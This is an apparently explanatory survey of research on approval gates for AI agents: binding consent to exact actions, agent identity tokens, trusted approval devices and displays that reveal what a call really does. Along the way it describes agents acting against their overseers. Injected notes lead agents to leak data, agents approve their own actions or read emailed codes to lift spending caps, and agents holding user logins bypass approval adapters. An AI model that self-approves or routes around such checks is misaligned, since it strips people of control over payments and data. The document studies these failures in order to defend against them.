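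The check and the action have to happen together, which is easy when one database holds everything but harder when the approval is on the firm's server and another company's service makes the payment. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a short-lived, single-use permission for the exact action. The firm's server checks everything and issues the reservation, and the payment service uses it up as it makes the payment.

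This leaves a short period in which Maria can withdraw her approval too late to stop the payment. If a reservation lasts for time τ and each machine's clock is wrong by at most ε, the payment can happen up to τ + 2ε after the server issues the reservation. With a 30-second reservation and clocks accurate to one second, that is 32 seconds. A shorter reservation shortens this period, but more payments will then fail because the network was slow.

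A recheck covers only the facts that someone thought to list. If Maria's firm doesn't record warnings about hacked suppliers, the software can't check for them. This is a good reason to keep expiry times short even when a system rechecks the facts, because unlisted facts have much less time to change during an approval that lasts an hour than during one that lasts a month.

### Retries

Maria's payment passes every check and the software sends it, but the connection drops before the bank replies. The bank may or may not have made the payment. If the software tries again, the supplier could be paid twice, for a total of 9,600 euros, but without a second attempt the supplier may receive nothing.

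Marking Maria's approval as used doesn't guarantee exactly one payment. If the software marks it before sending the payment, a failed connection can leave the approval used and nobody paid. If the software marks it afterwards, a crash between the two steps leaves the approval open for a second payment. Maria approved one payment, and she wouldn't care how many attempts it took.

The usual solution is an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) derives the key from a digest of the approval record. Every retry of Maria's payment then has the same label, and a bank that has already paid can return the original result instead of paying again.

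This works only if the outside service supports such keys. A payment company may well support them, but an ordinary mail server may send the email twice. If an action has gone through but the ledger has no record of it, the researchers' design blocks further actions on the same target or asks a person to review it. For Maria, that would mean phoning the bank before approving anything else for this supplier.

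### Guarded Commits: the approval as part of the workflow

Bindschaedler and colleagues focus mainly on where a system keeps its approvals. An approval is often a click in one program or a line in a log, while a different program carries out the action. This mattered less before agents, because the person who approved a change to a company's code usually also held the login needed to make it, so it couldn't happen without them. Now the agent may hold the login while the person reviews the change somewhere else. The agent can then go ahead without approval, and a log entry such as "Alice approved" doesn't show which version she saw.

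In their design, each decision goes into a ledger that the system can add to but not rewrite, along with the evidence the reviewer saw. A small program called an adapter holds the only login for the irreversible step. It performs the step only if four conditions hold:

- The work passed through the approval step that its route requires. If payments abroad need the finance director, Maria's approval on the domestic route doesn't count.
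- The decision was made under the version of the rules, and with the records, that the system fixed when the work began.
- The item about to go out matches the digest in the approval. If Maria edited it, the record contains digests of the original, the edit and the result, and only the edited version can go out.
- If the system reused an earlier decision or applied an automatic rule, the conditions for doing so hold and the ledger has a new record of it.

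Fixing the rules and records at the start makes it easier to reconstruct a decision months later. But none of the four conditions directly requires a check that the supplier's bank details haven't changed since Maria looked. A firm that wanted both protections could add Santos-Grueiro's check of current facts to the adapter.

The researchers tested the first condition on 999 artificial workflow plans. Some lacked an approval step, had the wrong kind of approval or had an approval that covered only some of the routes. The program accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. The researchers also rebuilt approval records from 271,035 past decisions about code changes, translations and writing suggestions. The data included the approved item in 252,386 cases, and in every one the rebuilt record gave the same digest. These tests show that the software does what its designers intended,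 but they did not involve a live agent or an attempt to get around the adapter.

The researchers also used the same data to simulate a system that skips a review if someone has already decided a matching case. For code changes, it could skip only 0.9% of reviews because exact matches were rare. For writing suggestions, it could skip 72%, but in about 38% of the skipped cases the earlier decision differed from the one the writer actually made.

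An automatic rule for translations did worse. It approved short, low-risk passages that had passed some basic checks, but a person had edited the text in roughly 63% of the extra reviews it skipped. Such a difference isn't necessarily an error, and writers have more freedom to change their minds than someone who checks invoices. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about applying an earlier approval to a new request, even when the two requests look the same.

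The design depends on keeping the login away from the agent, and Bindschaedler and colleagues leave that to whoever installs it. They note that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands where they can access the user's logins. An agent with that access could act without going through the adapter.

### Commands that depend on a file

Suppose the agent asks to run a script called "month_end.py", which prepares the firm's monthly payments. Maria's colleague in IT approves the command. If someone then rewrites the script, the command and its digest stay the same, but the command now does something else.

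One remedy is to include a digest of the file in the approval, as UT Austin's example does for the quiz questions. Santos-Grueiro treats a file's contents, and the location its path leads to, as facts that must still hold when the command runs. The software could also save a copy of the script with the frozen proposal and run that copy. These measures work for a self-contained file, but the behaviour of a script that loads other files or downloads code from the internet can still change unless the approval covers those as well.

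Even when the file sent exactly matches the one approved, the user may have approved the wrong file. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called "report.csv", which it then asks to send. If the user approved, binding would ensure that the auditor received exactly that file, including the raw data the user didn't want sent.

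### Consent integrity

In *What You Approve Is What Executes*, Weng (2026) combines binding an approval to one action with inspecting what a command will do. Weng calls the goal consent integrity and defines it for coding agents, whose approval requests often contain the agent's own summary of a command. Consent integrity has four requirements. A trusted program outside the agent must write the description, working from the action itself. The description must include the facts that matter for security, such as whether the command deletes data or contacts an outside server. The request and the answer must travel over a channel that the agent can't alter or use to answer the request itself. No other action may run under that approval.

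The second requirement is impossible to meet in full, because no program can work out what every command will do. Weng therefore defines a weaker version that depends on the program analysing the command. The program must report every security fact it can reliably extract, and must apply the label "uninspectable" or "high-risk" to anything it can't classify. The approver may then see a warning that the command can't be fully explained, but should never see a dangerous command presented as safe.

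When a command runs a script, Weng's prototype opens the file and analyses its contents. If it can't find the script or determine its effects, it labels the command uninspectable. The prototype also tracks where files came from during a session, so if the agent downloads a file and later runs it, the approver sees a warning about code from the internet.

The prototype ties each approval to a digest of the exact action, and it blocked all three attempts to substitute a different action after approval. Weng presents this as a demonstration that the code works, and three cases can't support a much stronger claim.

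Weng tested the command analysis on a much harder set, 1,330 examples from GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs. It flagged 90% of them and let the other 10% pass without a prompt. All the commands it missed used programs on its list of trusted tools. An earlier version missed 15%, and Weng reduced that partly by adding a check for commands that write outside the user's workspace.

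Weng also ran the prototype on 28,798 examples of normal use from another public collection. It labelled 87% of the commands uninspectable, usually because the tool wasn't on the trusted list. That many warnings about ordinary work would probably cause approval fatigue. Adding tools to the list would reduce the warnings, but each addition gives an attacker another program to misuse without triggering a prompt. The collection covers 6,503 tools, many of which a typical developer would rarely use, so the rate in daily work could be quite different.

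The prototype doesn't implement two parts of the guarantee. It doesn't intercept everything an agent does on a real computer, and it doesn't include the protected channel for requests and answers. An agent that can reach the network or the file system by another route can bypass the digest check. Weng's definition also doesn't require the approver to understand the request, so someone who misreads an accurate warning and clicks "approve" has still given valid consent.

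## Establishing who approves and for whom the agent acts

A digest can tie an approval to one exact payment, but it can't show that Maria gave the approval. If the agent can log in to the payment software as Maria, it can propose a payment of 4,800 euros and then approve it. The digest will match and the approval will be fresh. To catch this, the software has to identify which person or program took each step.

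### Four identities in one payment

The supplier's invoice involves four identities, which are easy to confuse:

| Identity | In Maria's firm | What can go wrong if the system doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal, for whom the agent acts | The firm | The agent may work on a stranger's instructions |
| Agent | The invoice agent | Nobody can trace an error to the program that made it |
| Approver | Maria | Anyone who can reach the gate can release the payment |
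| Account whose credentials the agent uses | A login to the payment software | The agent gets permissions meant for someone else |

One person can fill several of these roles. When Muse sold Matt Robb's keyboard, Robb was both the principal and the account owner, so the buyer received Muse's messages under Robb's name.

An agent that logs in with an employee's username and password leaves the same log entries as the employee. A small firm might still give its agent Maria's login, because the payment software then needs no changes. Suppose the log shows that "maria" created a payment at 10:42 and approved it at 10:43. Maria may have done both, she may have approved a payment that the agent prepared, or the agent may have done both without her. If the money went to the wrong account, the firm can't tell from the log whether Maria misread the request or never saw it.

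The shared login also disables other controls. A rule that nobody may approve their own payment would block every payment that the agent prepares and Maria approves, since both steps appear under her name. If the firm turns the rule off, the agent can approve payments it prepared. To revoke the agent's access, the firm would have to change Maria's password.

Services often log an agent's calls in the same way as the user's own, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. Agents that operate a web browser are an especially difficult case, because they click the same buttons as the user and bypass the controls that apply to calls between programs.

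The first remedy is to give the agent its own identity. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the available standards, cites an industry group's argument that every such identity needs an entry in a register and an "owner of record". In Maria's firm, the owner could be the IT manager, who would switch off the agent's access when the firm stops using the agent. Without an owner, a forgotten agent could keep its access to the accounts mailbox for years.

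### Tokens that contain two names

An agent with its own identity still needs permission to act for someone else. Programs usually get this permission through an access token, a piece of data they present instead of a password. OAuth, the most common standard for such tokens, lets a user grant a program limited access to an account.

South recommends tokens that identify both the user and the agent. Suppose Elena, the finance director, sets up the invoice agent on the firm's behalf. A simplified token might contain:

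`{"sub":"elena","act":"invoice-agent-3","scope":"prepare_payment"}`

The "sub" field, short for subject, identifies the person who delegated the authority. The "act" field identifies the agent using it, and the scope limits what the agent can do. The payment software can now let Elena approve payments while allowing her agent only to prepare them. The log shows both names, and the firm can withdraw the agent's token without locking Elena out.

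The token doesn't show that anyone approved this payment. Elena may have delegated the work in March, while Maria decides in June whether to pay the supplier's invoice. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design for agent logins, distinguishes delegation from approval with two flags on each action. The first means that the agent is acting within a mandate, a statement of its permitted actions that a person signed earlier. The second means that a person approved this specific action, and it must come with that person's signature. A payment service could require the second flag for transfers and accept the first for looking up an invoice.

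Tokens with two names work well over one hop, from a user to an agent to a service, when a single organisation runs everything. The firm's identity system issues the token, and the payment software already trusts that system.

Establishing for whom an agent acts is much harder when agents call other agents. Suppose the invoice agent asks an agent at the firm's accountants to check the tax on an invoice, and that agent asks a third company's agent to look up the supplier. The third agent then requests a record from Maria's firm. The firm's software has to verify the whole chain back to Elena, even though the three organisations issue identities in different ways and can't inspect each other's systems. Permissions should also shrink at each step, because an agent that checks tax doesn't need to see the firm's bank balance.

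South describes two ways to shrink them. In the first, each agent asks a central server for a narrower token to pass on. The server can stop issuing tokens once Elena withdraws her permission, but every step takes longer and all the organisations have to trust the server. In the second, the token's format lets any holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. This is faster, but if Elena withdraws her permission, nobody can immediately cancel the copies agents have already passed on. South considers this problem largely unsolved and suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a token, which at least caps the damage.

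If the whole finance team instructs one shared agent in a chat channel, a trainee could ask it to do something that only Elena is allowed to do. South found no widely used protocol for an agent that serves several people with different permissions. A cautious firm could give the agent only the permissions that everyone in the channel has, but the agent would then be less useful to Elena.

### NIST's concept paper and what followed

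In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents, and asked the public for advice (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). Its questions include how to handle delegation when an agent acts "on behalf of" someone, how to link an agent's identity to a human's when a person must approve, and how to trace an agent's action back to a human authorisation in a way that nobody can later deny.

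The proposed project covers agents inside organisations, where the owner can control both the agents and the systems they use. It leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, at least at first. The project would help Maria's firm with its own invoice agent but not with a chain that passes through an unfamiliar company.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a November talk (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). In an August post, NIST discussed weak identity practices that respondents had raised and acknowledged that many had troubled identity systems for decades (Fisher, 2026, *Back to the Future*). NIST finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse in September (NIST, 2026) and published a post on design principles for agent identity systems in October (Booth, 2026, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management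 Systems*).

By mid-November, NIST's cybersecurity centre had released a summary of the comments and was still inviting more, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"). The centre was still planning the demonstration, so firms deploying agents now will have to choose an approach before NIST has tested one.

### A channel the agent can't write to

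*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) found that agents built on many recent models have treated a stranger's words as their owner's. An agent therefore shouldn't be the one to report that an approver has agreed. The approver's answer should go to the gate by a route that the agent can't use.

An agent may have access to the separate channel meant for its owner's approval. Circle, a company that offers cryptocurrency wallets for agents, lets owners set a daily spending cap. To change the cap, someone must enter a code that Circle emails to the owner. An agent with access to the owner's inbox can read the code and enter it. After the researchers reported the problem, Circle added a warning to its documentation against ever giving an agent unrestricted access to that email account. The warning is sensible, but many people use an agent because they want it to handle their email.

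Breckenridge and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose everything that passes between Maria and the payment service goes through a computer that the agent controls, and she and the service share no secret at the start. Her approval message can depend only on what the computer showed her and on her decision to say yes. The agent saw everything she saw, so it can produce the same message and supply the "yes" itself. The service can't tell the two messages apart, so any procedure that accepts Maria's approvals will also accept the agent's. A password wouldn't help for long, because the agent could record it the first time she typed it.

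The assumption that an agent has complete control of the computer is strong, since many agents run with much less access. It is still plausible, because Magentic-UI's agent approved its own actions when its protections were off.

The solution is a trusted device that the agent can't control, such as a phone or a small gadget with its own screen. The device has to protect its communication with Maria in at least one direction, for example by showing her a one-time code that the agent can't read or by accepting a button press that the agent can't fake. It also needs a protected link with the payment service, secured, for example, by a key that lets the service recognise the device's messages. The researchers prove that these conditions are necessary and sufficient.

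Maria doesn't have to answer right away. South describes an existing standard, Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, that sends a request to the user's own device while the agent continues with other work. The request can include a short message about the action. The gate should write this message rather than the agent.

### What a passkey signature proves

Many phones and laptops already have a suitable way to sign an approval. A passkey is a login method that replaces a password with a pair of cryptographic keys, which the user unlocks with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. An approval could work like this:

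1. When Maria enrols, her phone creates a private key, which it keeps, and a public key, which the payment service stores under her name.
2. When a payment needs approval, the service sends the phone a challenge. For an ordinary login this is a random value, but here it is a digest of the approval request.
3. The phone shows the payment and asks for Maria's fingerprint. If she agrees, it signs the challenge with the private key.
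4. The service checks the signature with the public key. Anyone who has the public key can make this check, but only the private key can produce the signature.

The receipt format in Schrock (2026), *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, uses this method. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) hosts the draft but hasn't made it a standard, and Schrock works for EMILIA Protocol, the company behind the format.

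In the draft, the approver signs a digest of the action together with the version of the rules, the name of the agent that asked, the service that should receive the approval, and an expiry time. In its example, a $2.4 million transfer needs two approvers, who have 15 minutes to sign. The receipt also contains a record that the approval has been used and a proof that it appears in a log. An auditor can therefore check the receipt years later, even if the company that ran the approval system has closed. Refusals are signed too, so that there is evidence of who refused if a dispute arises later.

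A valid signature proves that a particular key signed this exact request. If the service requires a fingerprint or PIN, the signature also shows that the device checked it first. It doesn't prove that the key belonged to Maria, because whoever controls the directory that links keys to names could add their own key under her name. Schrock therefore wants the firm, rather than the supplier of the approval system, to sign the directory. If the supplier runs the directory, someone at the firm must confirm each new entry.

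The signature also can't prove what Maria saw. A compromised screen could show 4,800 euros while the phone signs a request for 48,000. Schrock calls this the gravest risk in the design. The draft requires the signing program to build its display from the data it signs. For the largest payments, it also requires a second display that the supplier of the approval system doesn't control. Even with these safeguards, the signature wouldn't show that Maria understood the payment or felt free to refuse it.

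The design is also unfinished. Its checking programs in three languages agree, but they come from the same project, so they could all contain the same mistake. An outside program passed 164 test cases in July 2026, before the latest version of the draft added more rules.

### "Inalienable" approval

Suppose Maria uses a security key, a small device that plugs into her computer and has a touch sensor but no screen. The private key can't leave the device, and software can't fake her touch. But she has to rely on the computer to see what she is approving. An agent that controls the computer could show the supplier's invoice in the browser and send the device a different payment to sign. Security keys work well for logging in, where there is no payment to misrepresent.

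Breckenridge and colleagues use the term "inalienable human-in-the-loop" for a design in which an agent can't produce or take over a person's approval. The weak version assumes that the person is honest. The strong version must still hold if Maria gets tired of the prompts and tries to let the agent answer for her. The researchers compared common methods:

| Method | Main weakness | Version it achieves |
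|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text or email | An agent with access to the messages can read it | Neither |
| Authenticator app with six-digit codes | It doesn't show the action, and the agent can copy the secret during set-up | Neither |
| Security key without a screen | It can't show what it is signing | Neither |
| Push-approval app such as Duo | The service can't confirm that the signing key is inside the real app | Neither |
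| Bank card reader with a keypad | The owner can leave the card in a connected reader and share the PIN | Weak |
| Countersign on an Android phone | It depends on the phone's operating system being intact | Strong |
| Countersign on a Ledger hardware wallet | It needs a separate device | Strong |

Countersign is the researchers' prototype. On Android, the app displays the action and requires a fingerprint or other biometric check for every signature. Google's security services give the payment service evidence that the app is genuine and the operating system unmodified. Apple provides less of this evidence, so the iPhone version depends on nobody having removed the phone's built-in restrictions. The private key has no backup, because Maria could give a backup to the agent. If she loses her phone, she has to enrol a new one.

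The researchers tested the system on one device of each kind and didn't study whether people read the requests. A payment service would also have to change its software to accept these signatures. That effort is hard to justify for small purchases such as printer paper, but it could make sense for large transfers or changes to the agent's own permissions.

Maria's firm can get much of the benefit with less work. If the agent runs on a server and she approves on a phone it can't reach, an ordinary passkey would probably prevent the most likely forms of self-approval. The firm would also have to turn off the fallback methods, since an agent that can't use the passkey might still be able to request a code by email.

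### Who has the authority to approve

Once the gate has confirmed that Maria approved the payment, it still has to check that she was entitled to. Schrock's draft prevents self-approval by rejecting an approval if the approver is also the requester. The service must also take the list of approvers from its own rules. If it accepted a list that came with the request, the agent could choose whoever was most likely to approve.

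Checking that the approver isn't the agent isn't always enough. Firms have long practised separation of duties, which divides a sensitive task so that no one person controls all of it. For example, the employee who adds a supplier to the records shouldn't also approve payments to that supplier. Suppose Maria tells the agent to add a new supplier and prepare a payment, and then approves the payment herself. The basic rule allows this because the agent is formally the requester, but Maria has controlled both the supplier record and the payment.

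The gate can catch this if it also compares the approver with the user named in the agent's token. A match is normal for private customers, who are entitled to approve purchases they asked for. In a firm, if the two match on a large payment, the gate should send the request to someone else.

Some actions justify two approvers. In Schrock's draft, each person signs a separate request for the same action, and one signature alone gives the agent no authority. Both requests contain an identifier for that attempt. Without it, an attacker could combine one approver's signature from Monday with the other's from a different attempt on Thursday to authorize a payment the two never approved together.

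The benefit depends on whether the second person checks the payment. If Maria and Elena each missed 40% of wrong payments, about the rate in Yan's user study, and did so independently, both would miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4). But if Elena approves everything that Maria has approved, the firm still misses 40% and pays for two people's time. Their errors will probably overlap somewhat, because both rely on the same screen and may trust each other's judgement. The firm could reduce the overlap by giving them different tasks, such as having Maria compare the invoice with the order while Elena phones the supplier to confirm a new account number.

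Requiring two approvers also doesn't prevent fraud if the two conspire or if one person controls both accounts. Schrock acknowledges this and claims only that signatures make such fraud easier to trace.

### Approvals that arrive through another agent

Suppose the firm also has a purchasing agent, which tells the invoice agent that "Maria has approved this payment". The message could be true, or Maria may have approved a different amount, or the purchasing agent may have misunderstood her or read a false statement in an email. The invoice agent can't tell which from the message alone.

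The gate should treat the purchasing agent's message as an unverified claim and check its own records for Maria's approval. If it finds none, it should request her approval. The purchasing agent could also forward Maria's signed approval, which the gate can verify without relying on the agent. The approval must still match the exact action, so Maria's signature on an order for ten chairs can't authorize the payment for them.

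Relaying an approval is different from delegating the authority to approve. Maria may want her colleague Jonas to approve payments while she is on holiday. Under Schrock's draft, Jonas can approve only what Maria has delegated to him and could have approved herself. If her limit is 10,000 euros and she delegates "all supplier payments", he can approve supplier payments of up to 10,000 euros. The draft recommends at most two such delegations in a row, each with its own signature. The project's reference software doesn't yet check these delegations, so a firm that adopted it would have to add the check.

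Maria could also try to delegate her approvals to an agent. The firm may have good reasons to let software review small payments, but it should then record the decision as the software's. If the log shows Maria's name, an auditor will conclude that a person looked at the payment.

### The record, and who takes the blame

Suppose the supplier calls in July to say that the 4,800 euros never arrived. To find out what happened, the firm needs a record with:

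- the principal, the agent and its version, the approver, and the account that the agent used
- the exact action, including the amount and the account number
- what the approver saw
- the rule that required approval, and the version in force that day
- the decision, and the times of the request and the answer
- what happened afterwards, including failed attempts and retries

The agent must not be able to edit this record. The firm should also limit who can read it, because a detailed log of what an agent does for someone can reveal a great deal about that person. Schrock advises against long free-text explanations from the agent because they could put confidential details into a record that the firm keeps for years.

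Strong proof of identity makes it harder to avoid responsibility. With Countersign, Maria couldn't plausibly claim that the agent had faked her approval. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest that such proof could help organisations show they comply with the human oversight rules in the European Union's AI Act. They add that it would be evidence of approval but "not evidence of due attention".

A serious objection is that a named approver can be blamed for a decision she had no real chance to judge. Suppose Maria receives 80 requests a day, can't see that the supplier's account number changed last week, and has a manager who wants the queue empty by noon. She approves a payment to a fraudster. Her signature is genuine, so the firm can call it her mistake, even though the agent misread a fake invoice and the firm set the workload and designed the screen.

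Maria is likely to be blamed, as the objection says, but removing the signature wouldn't protect her. If the agent used her login, the firm could blame her for payments she had never seen. A reliable record can show that she didn't approve those. It can also support her case on the payments she did approve, if it shows how many requests she had that day and whether the screen included the changed account number.

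Schrock advises organisations to monitor how quickly people sign and how often they refuse, and to run drills, with the approvers' consent, in which the display doesn't match the request. Very short signing times suggest that people aren't reading. A manager could use the same figures to discipline Maria for approving a payment in four seconds, but if she has 80 requests to clear along with her other work, the manager should first reduce that number or assign more reviewers.

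## What the approver is shown

Maria can sign a payment request on a device the agent can't reach and still approve the wrong payment if the description on her screen is wrong. Suppose the agent writes the description "Invoice 2026-117, 4,800 euros, to our usual supplier", but the tool call contains an account number the supplier has never used. The agent may have misread the invoice, left out a detail that seemed minor or followed instructions hidden in an email. Maria can't tell, because she sees only the agent's description. Binding her approval to a digest of the tool call doesn't help, since the digest will match the call even though she never saw it.

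### Building the display from the call

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, express this problem with two functions. When an agent works in a web browser, an ordinary approval prompt takes its description from the labels on the page and the model's own text:

description = f(page labels, model's text)

Whoever controls the page can influence both. A trustworthy prompt would use the values the software is about to act on, together with the instruction the user typed:

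description = g(actual values, user's instruction)

Maria's payment software could fill a fixed template from the frozen copy of the call, then look up the account's owner in the firm's supplier records. If the account wasn't there, her screen would show "account not in supplier records", whatever the agent had written about it.

The Model Context Protocol specification (2024) recommends showing users a tool's inputs before calling it, and the 2025 revision keeps that advice. Neither version requires it, and raw inputs can be hard to read. Kodathala and colleagues tested displays built from the call, using language models rather than people as approvers, and found that they raised the share of attacks caught from 30% to 98%.

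### The Verifiable Action Card

Irshad and colleagues built such a display for browser agents. It applies the principle behind Weng's consent integrity to web pages, where a button's label may not match what the button does. When the agent is about to submit something, the browser takes these steps:

1. It reads the destination site, recipient, amount and any attached file from the underlying form, and doesn't rely on the button's label.
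2. It compares those values with the user's typed instruction. It marks the action as elevated risk if the user never mentioned the recipient or amount, or only asked for information.
3. It shows the values, their origin and any warning on a card in the browser's own interface, where the web page can't cover or restyle it. "Deny" is the default.
4. If the user approves, it checks that the outgoing request still has the approved recipient and amount.

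The browser also marks all text from web pages as untrusted before the model reads it. This mattered least in the tests, because the card worked equally well without it.

The researchers used 13 attack scenarios and 11 ordinary tasks. Attacks succeeded in 78% of trials with no gate, 72% with a prompt based on the page's labels, and none with the card. The agents completed 78% of the ordinary tasks with the card, slightly fewer than the 80% they completed without any gate.

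The researchers used a simulated approver that refused every action the card marked as elevated risk. The zero therefore means that the software flagged or stopped every attack, and we don't know how often a busy person would heed the warning. With the ordinary prompt, the simulated approver refused only if the description contained an alarming verb that didn't fit the task. Irshad and colleagues attribute the whole gap to the card's accuracy. That seems too strong, since the card also included an explicit warning that the simulated approver always obeyed.

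The warning rule would also need changing for Maria's firm. In the ordinary test tasks, the user had named any outside recipient and amount, and the card didn't wrongly block any of the tasks. But Maria tells her agent to "pay this month's invoices", so the amounts and account numbers come from the invoices. The card would mark every payment as elevated risk, and she would soon learn to ignore the warning. Comparing each payment with the matching order and the supplier's record would give her a more useful warning.

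### When an accurate call isn't enough

A display can reproduce a command exactly without revealing what it will do, as with the month-end script. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command to clean and rebuild a software project. In one project, the command deletes only files that the computer can recreate, but in another it deletes the source code and its whole history, because a file in that project defines "clean" differently.

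A system called Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace and runs the agent's command there before anyone approves it. Caper then writes a short report of the files that changed, the passwords or keys that the command read, and any attempts to contact the network. A separate model compares the report with the user's request. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

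In a benchmark of 682 coding tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 14.8% for each of six existing systems. A second benchmark hid the harm inside a tool that the command started. Caper's harm rate there was 7.8%, and the other six systems had rates of at least 35.3%. Caper also blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions of these tasks, which had the same request and command but a safe tool. The low false-alarm rate matters as much as the low harm rate, because an approver could also avoid harm by refusing everything.

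The approver in these tests was a model, so the tests don't show how well people would use the reports. The method also works only for effects that the software can reverse. Wu and colleagues turn off outside network access during the trial run, and the software can't test a 4,800-euro payment by sending it. Maria's software could still show her facts it can look up, such as whether the firm has paid this account before.

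### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

A call can be accurate and its immediate effect clear even when the user has prohibited the action. In the auditor case from Hossain and colleagues, "report.csv" contained raw invoice data instead of summary totals. A display built from the final call would show a permitted email tool sending an ordinary-looking attachment to an approved auditor. To detect the violation, someone has to connect the attachment to the data it came from and to the user's original restriction.

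Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a payment to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the call itself. Highlighting the recipient helps the approver catch a local violation, but it would reassure them in the auditor case because the recipient is correct.

Cumulative violations can happen without an attacker. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical insurer that requires a manager to review any customer with more than $250,000 in recent losses. The software checks the total when it is $210,000 and lets the application through. Another document then adds a valid $75,000 claim, which brings the total to $285,000. The software doesn't repeat the check, so the customer gets an automatic quote.

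Judgement calls can have the same effect. In another of their examples, three or more irregularities in an application require escalation, and the software finds four. One component treats two addresses as the same property, another removes a loss as a duplicate, and a third dismisses a difference in floor area as too small to matter. Each decision is reasonable, but only one irregularity remains, so nobody escalates the application. An approver who sees "irregularities: 1" has the correct current count but can't tell that three decisions reduced it from four.

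Kurady and colleagues argue that better checks on individual steps can't solve this, because no single step contains all the evidence. They propose recalculating the total or the count from the original documents before the final decision. The paper's examples are invented, and it doesn't measure how common such failures are, but its reasoning applies to any process in which the facts change after a check.

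### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval display for these cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It follows four principles:

- Restate the user's intent. The screen quotes the original instruction, "summary totals only", so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
- Bind the review to the exact action. The tool, file and recipient come from the recorded call, and the software checks them again if they change.
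- Combine the action and its history into one consequence. A statement above the buttons begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and adds that sending it would give it to the auditor.
- Keep every claim checkable. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind the statement, and the screen shows missing evidence as missing.

Some independent evidence supports restating the instruction. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners cared about whether an agent had permission, but also about whether its action matched what they had asked for, whether they could undo it and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

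To write the consequence statement, the software has to know where a file's contents came from. A recorder outside the agent logs each tool call and its observed effects. When the agent reads some files and writes a new one, the new file inherits the history of everything the agent read:

L(new file) ⊇ L(input 1) ∪ L(input 2) ∪ …

L is a file's lineage, the set of sources behind it. The symbol ⊇ means that the new file's lineage contains at least all the sources on the right. If the agent reads the invoices and a list of office addresses and then writes "report.csv", the report inherits the lineage of both, even if the agent used only the addresses. If the agent then copies the report to "final.csv", the copy inherits the same lineage, so renaming a file doesn't hide where it came from.

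The rule is deliberately cautious. Lineage alone can't settle the auditor case, because a proper summary and the forbidden file would both come from the raw invoices. The record must also show what the agent did with the invoices, such as adding up the amounts or copying the rows.

The software classifies the pending action as allowed, a violation or unknown. "Unknown" means the record is too incomplete to decide, perhaps because a tool had effects the recorder couldn't observe. The reviewer sees the consequence but not this verdict, and has to compare the consequence with the instruction.

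All of this depends on keeping the record outside the agent. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, found that records of where results came from were complete in 69% of cases when models wrote them and in all cases when the software running the agents kept them.

Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor on 120 points where an agent was about to break the user's rules. It identified 107 violations, returned "unknown" for six and missed seven. It raised five false alarms at 120 harmless points. The share of cumulative violations it found fell from 86% to 60% without the links between files, and to 64% with parts of the record missing. The test cases were scripted variations on 24 templates, so a firm shouldn't expect the same rates in its own systems. When the monitor misses a violation, the reviewer may see a clear and reassuring screen for an action the user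 has forbidden.

### Eighty reviewers and four displays

Hossain and colleagues also tested the display on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, with 20 people assigned to each of four displays. After two practice cases, each person made 12 decisions, half about requests that broke the user's rules and half about harmless ones, for a total of 960. The cases involved email and calendars, cloud documents and purchasing, with up to 12 steps before the request.

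The ordinary prompt gave a short description of the action, and the exact-call display added the values in the tool call. The log also included the user's original instruction and every earlier event in time order. The ledger contained the same facts as the log but connected the relevant ones and stated their combined consequence.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
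|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Unsafe approvals fell by about 31 percentage points from the ordinary prompt to the ledger. Roughly 23 of those points came from giving people more information, and the other eight came from organising it. The effect of organising is less certain. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. After adjusting for differences between cases and people, the researchers estimated a reduction of 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The ledger may well be better than the log, but the study is also consistent with no difference.

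The evidence that the ledger saves time compared with the log is a little stronger. The estimated saving was 5.4 seconds per decision, and the interval just excludes zero. But the ledger doubled the median time compared with the ordinary prompt, and people rated the work as much more demanding.

The ledger didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with each display. That is close to the ledger's overall rate, so these cases weren't unusually hard for its users. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the ledger's single sentence may compress a long chain too much, and that a small diagram or a step-by-step explanation might work better.

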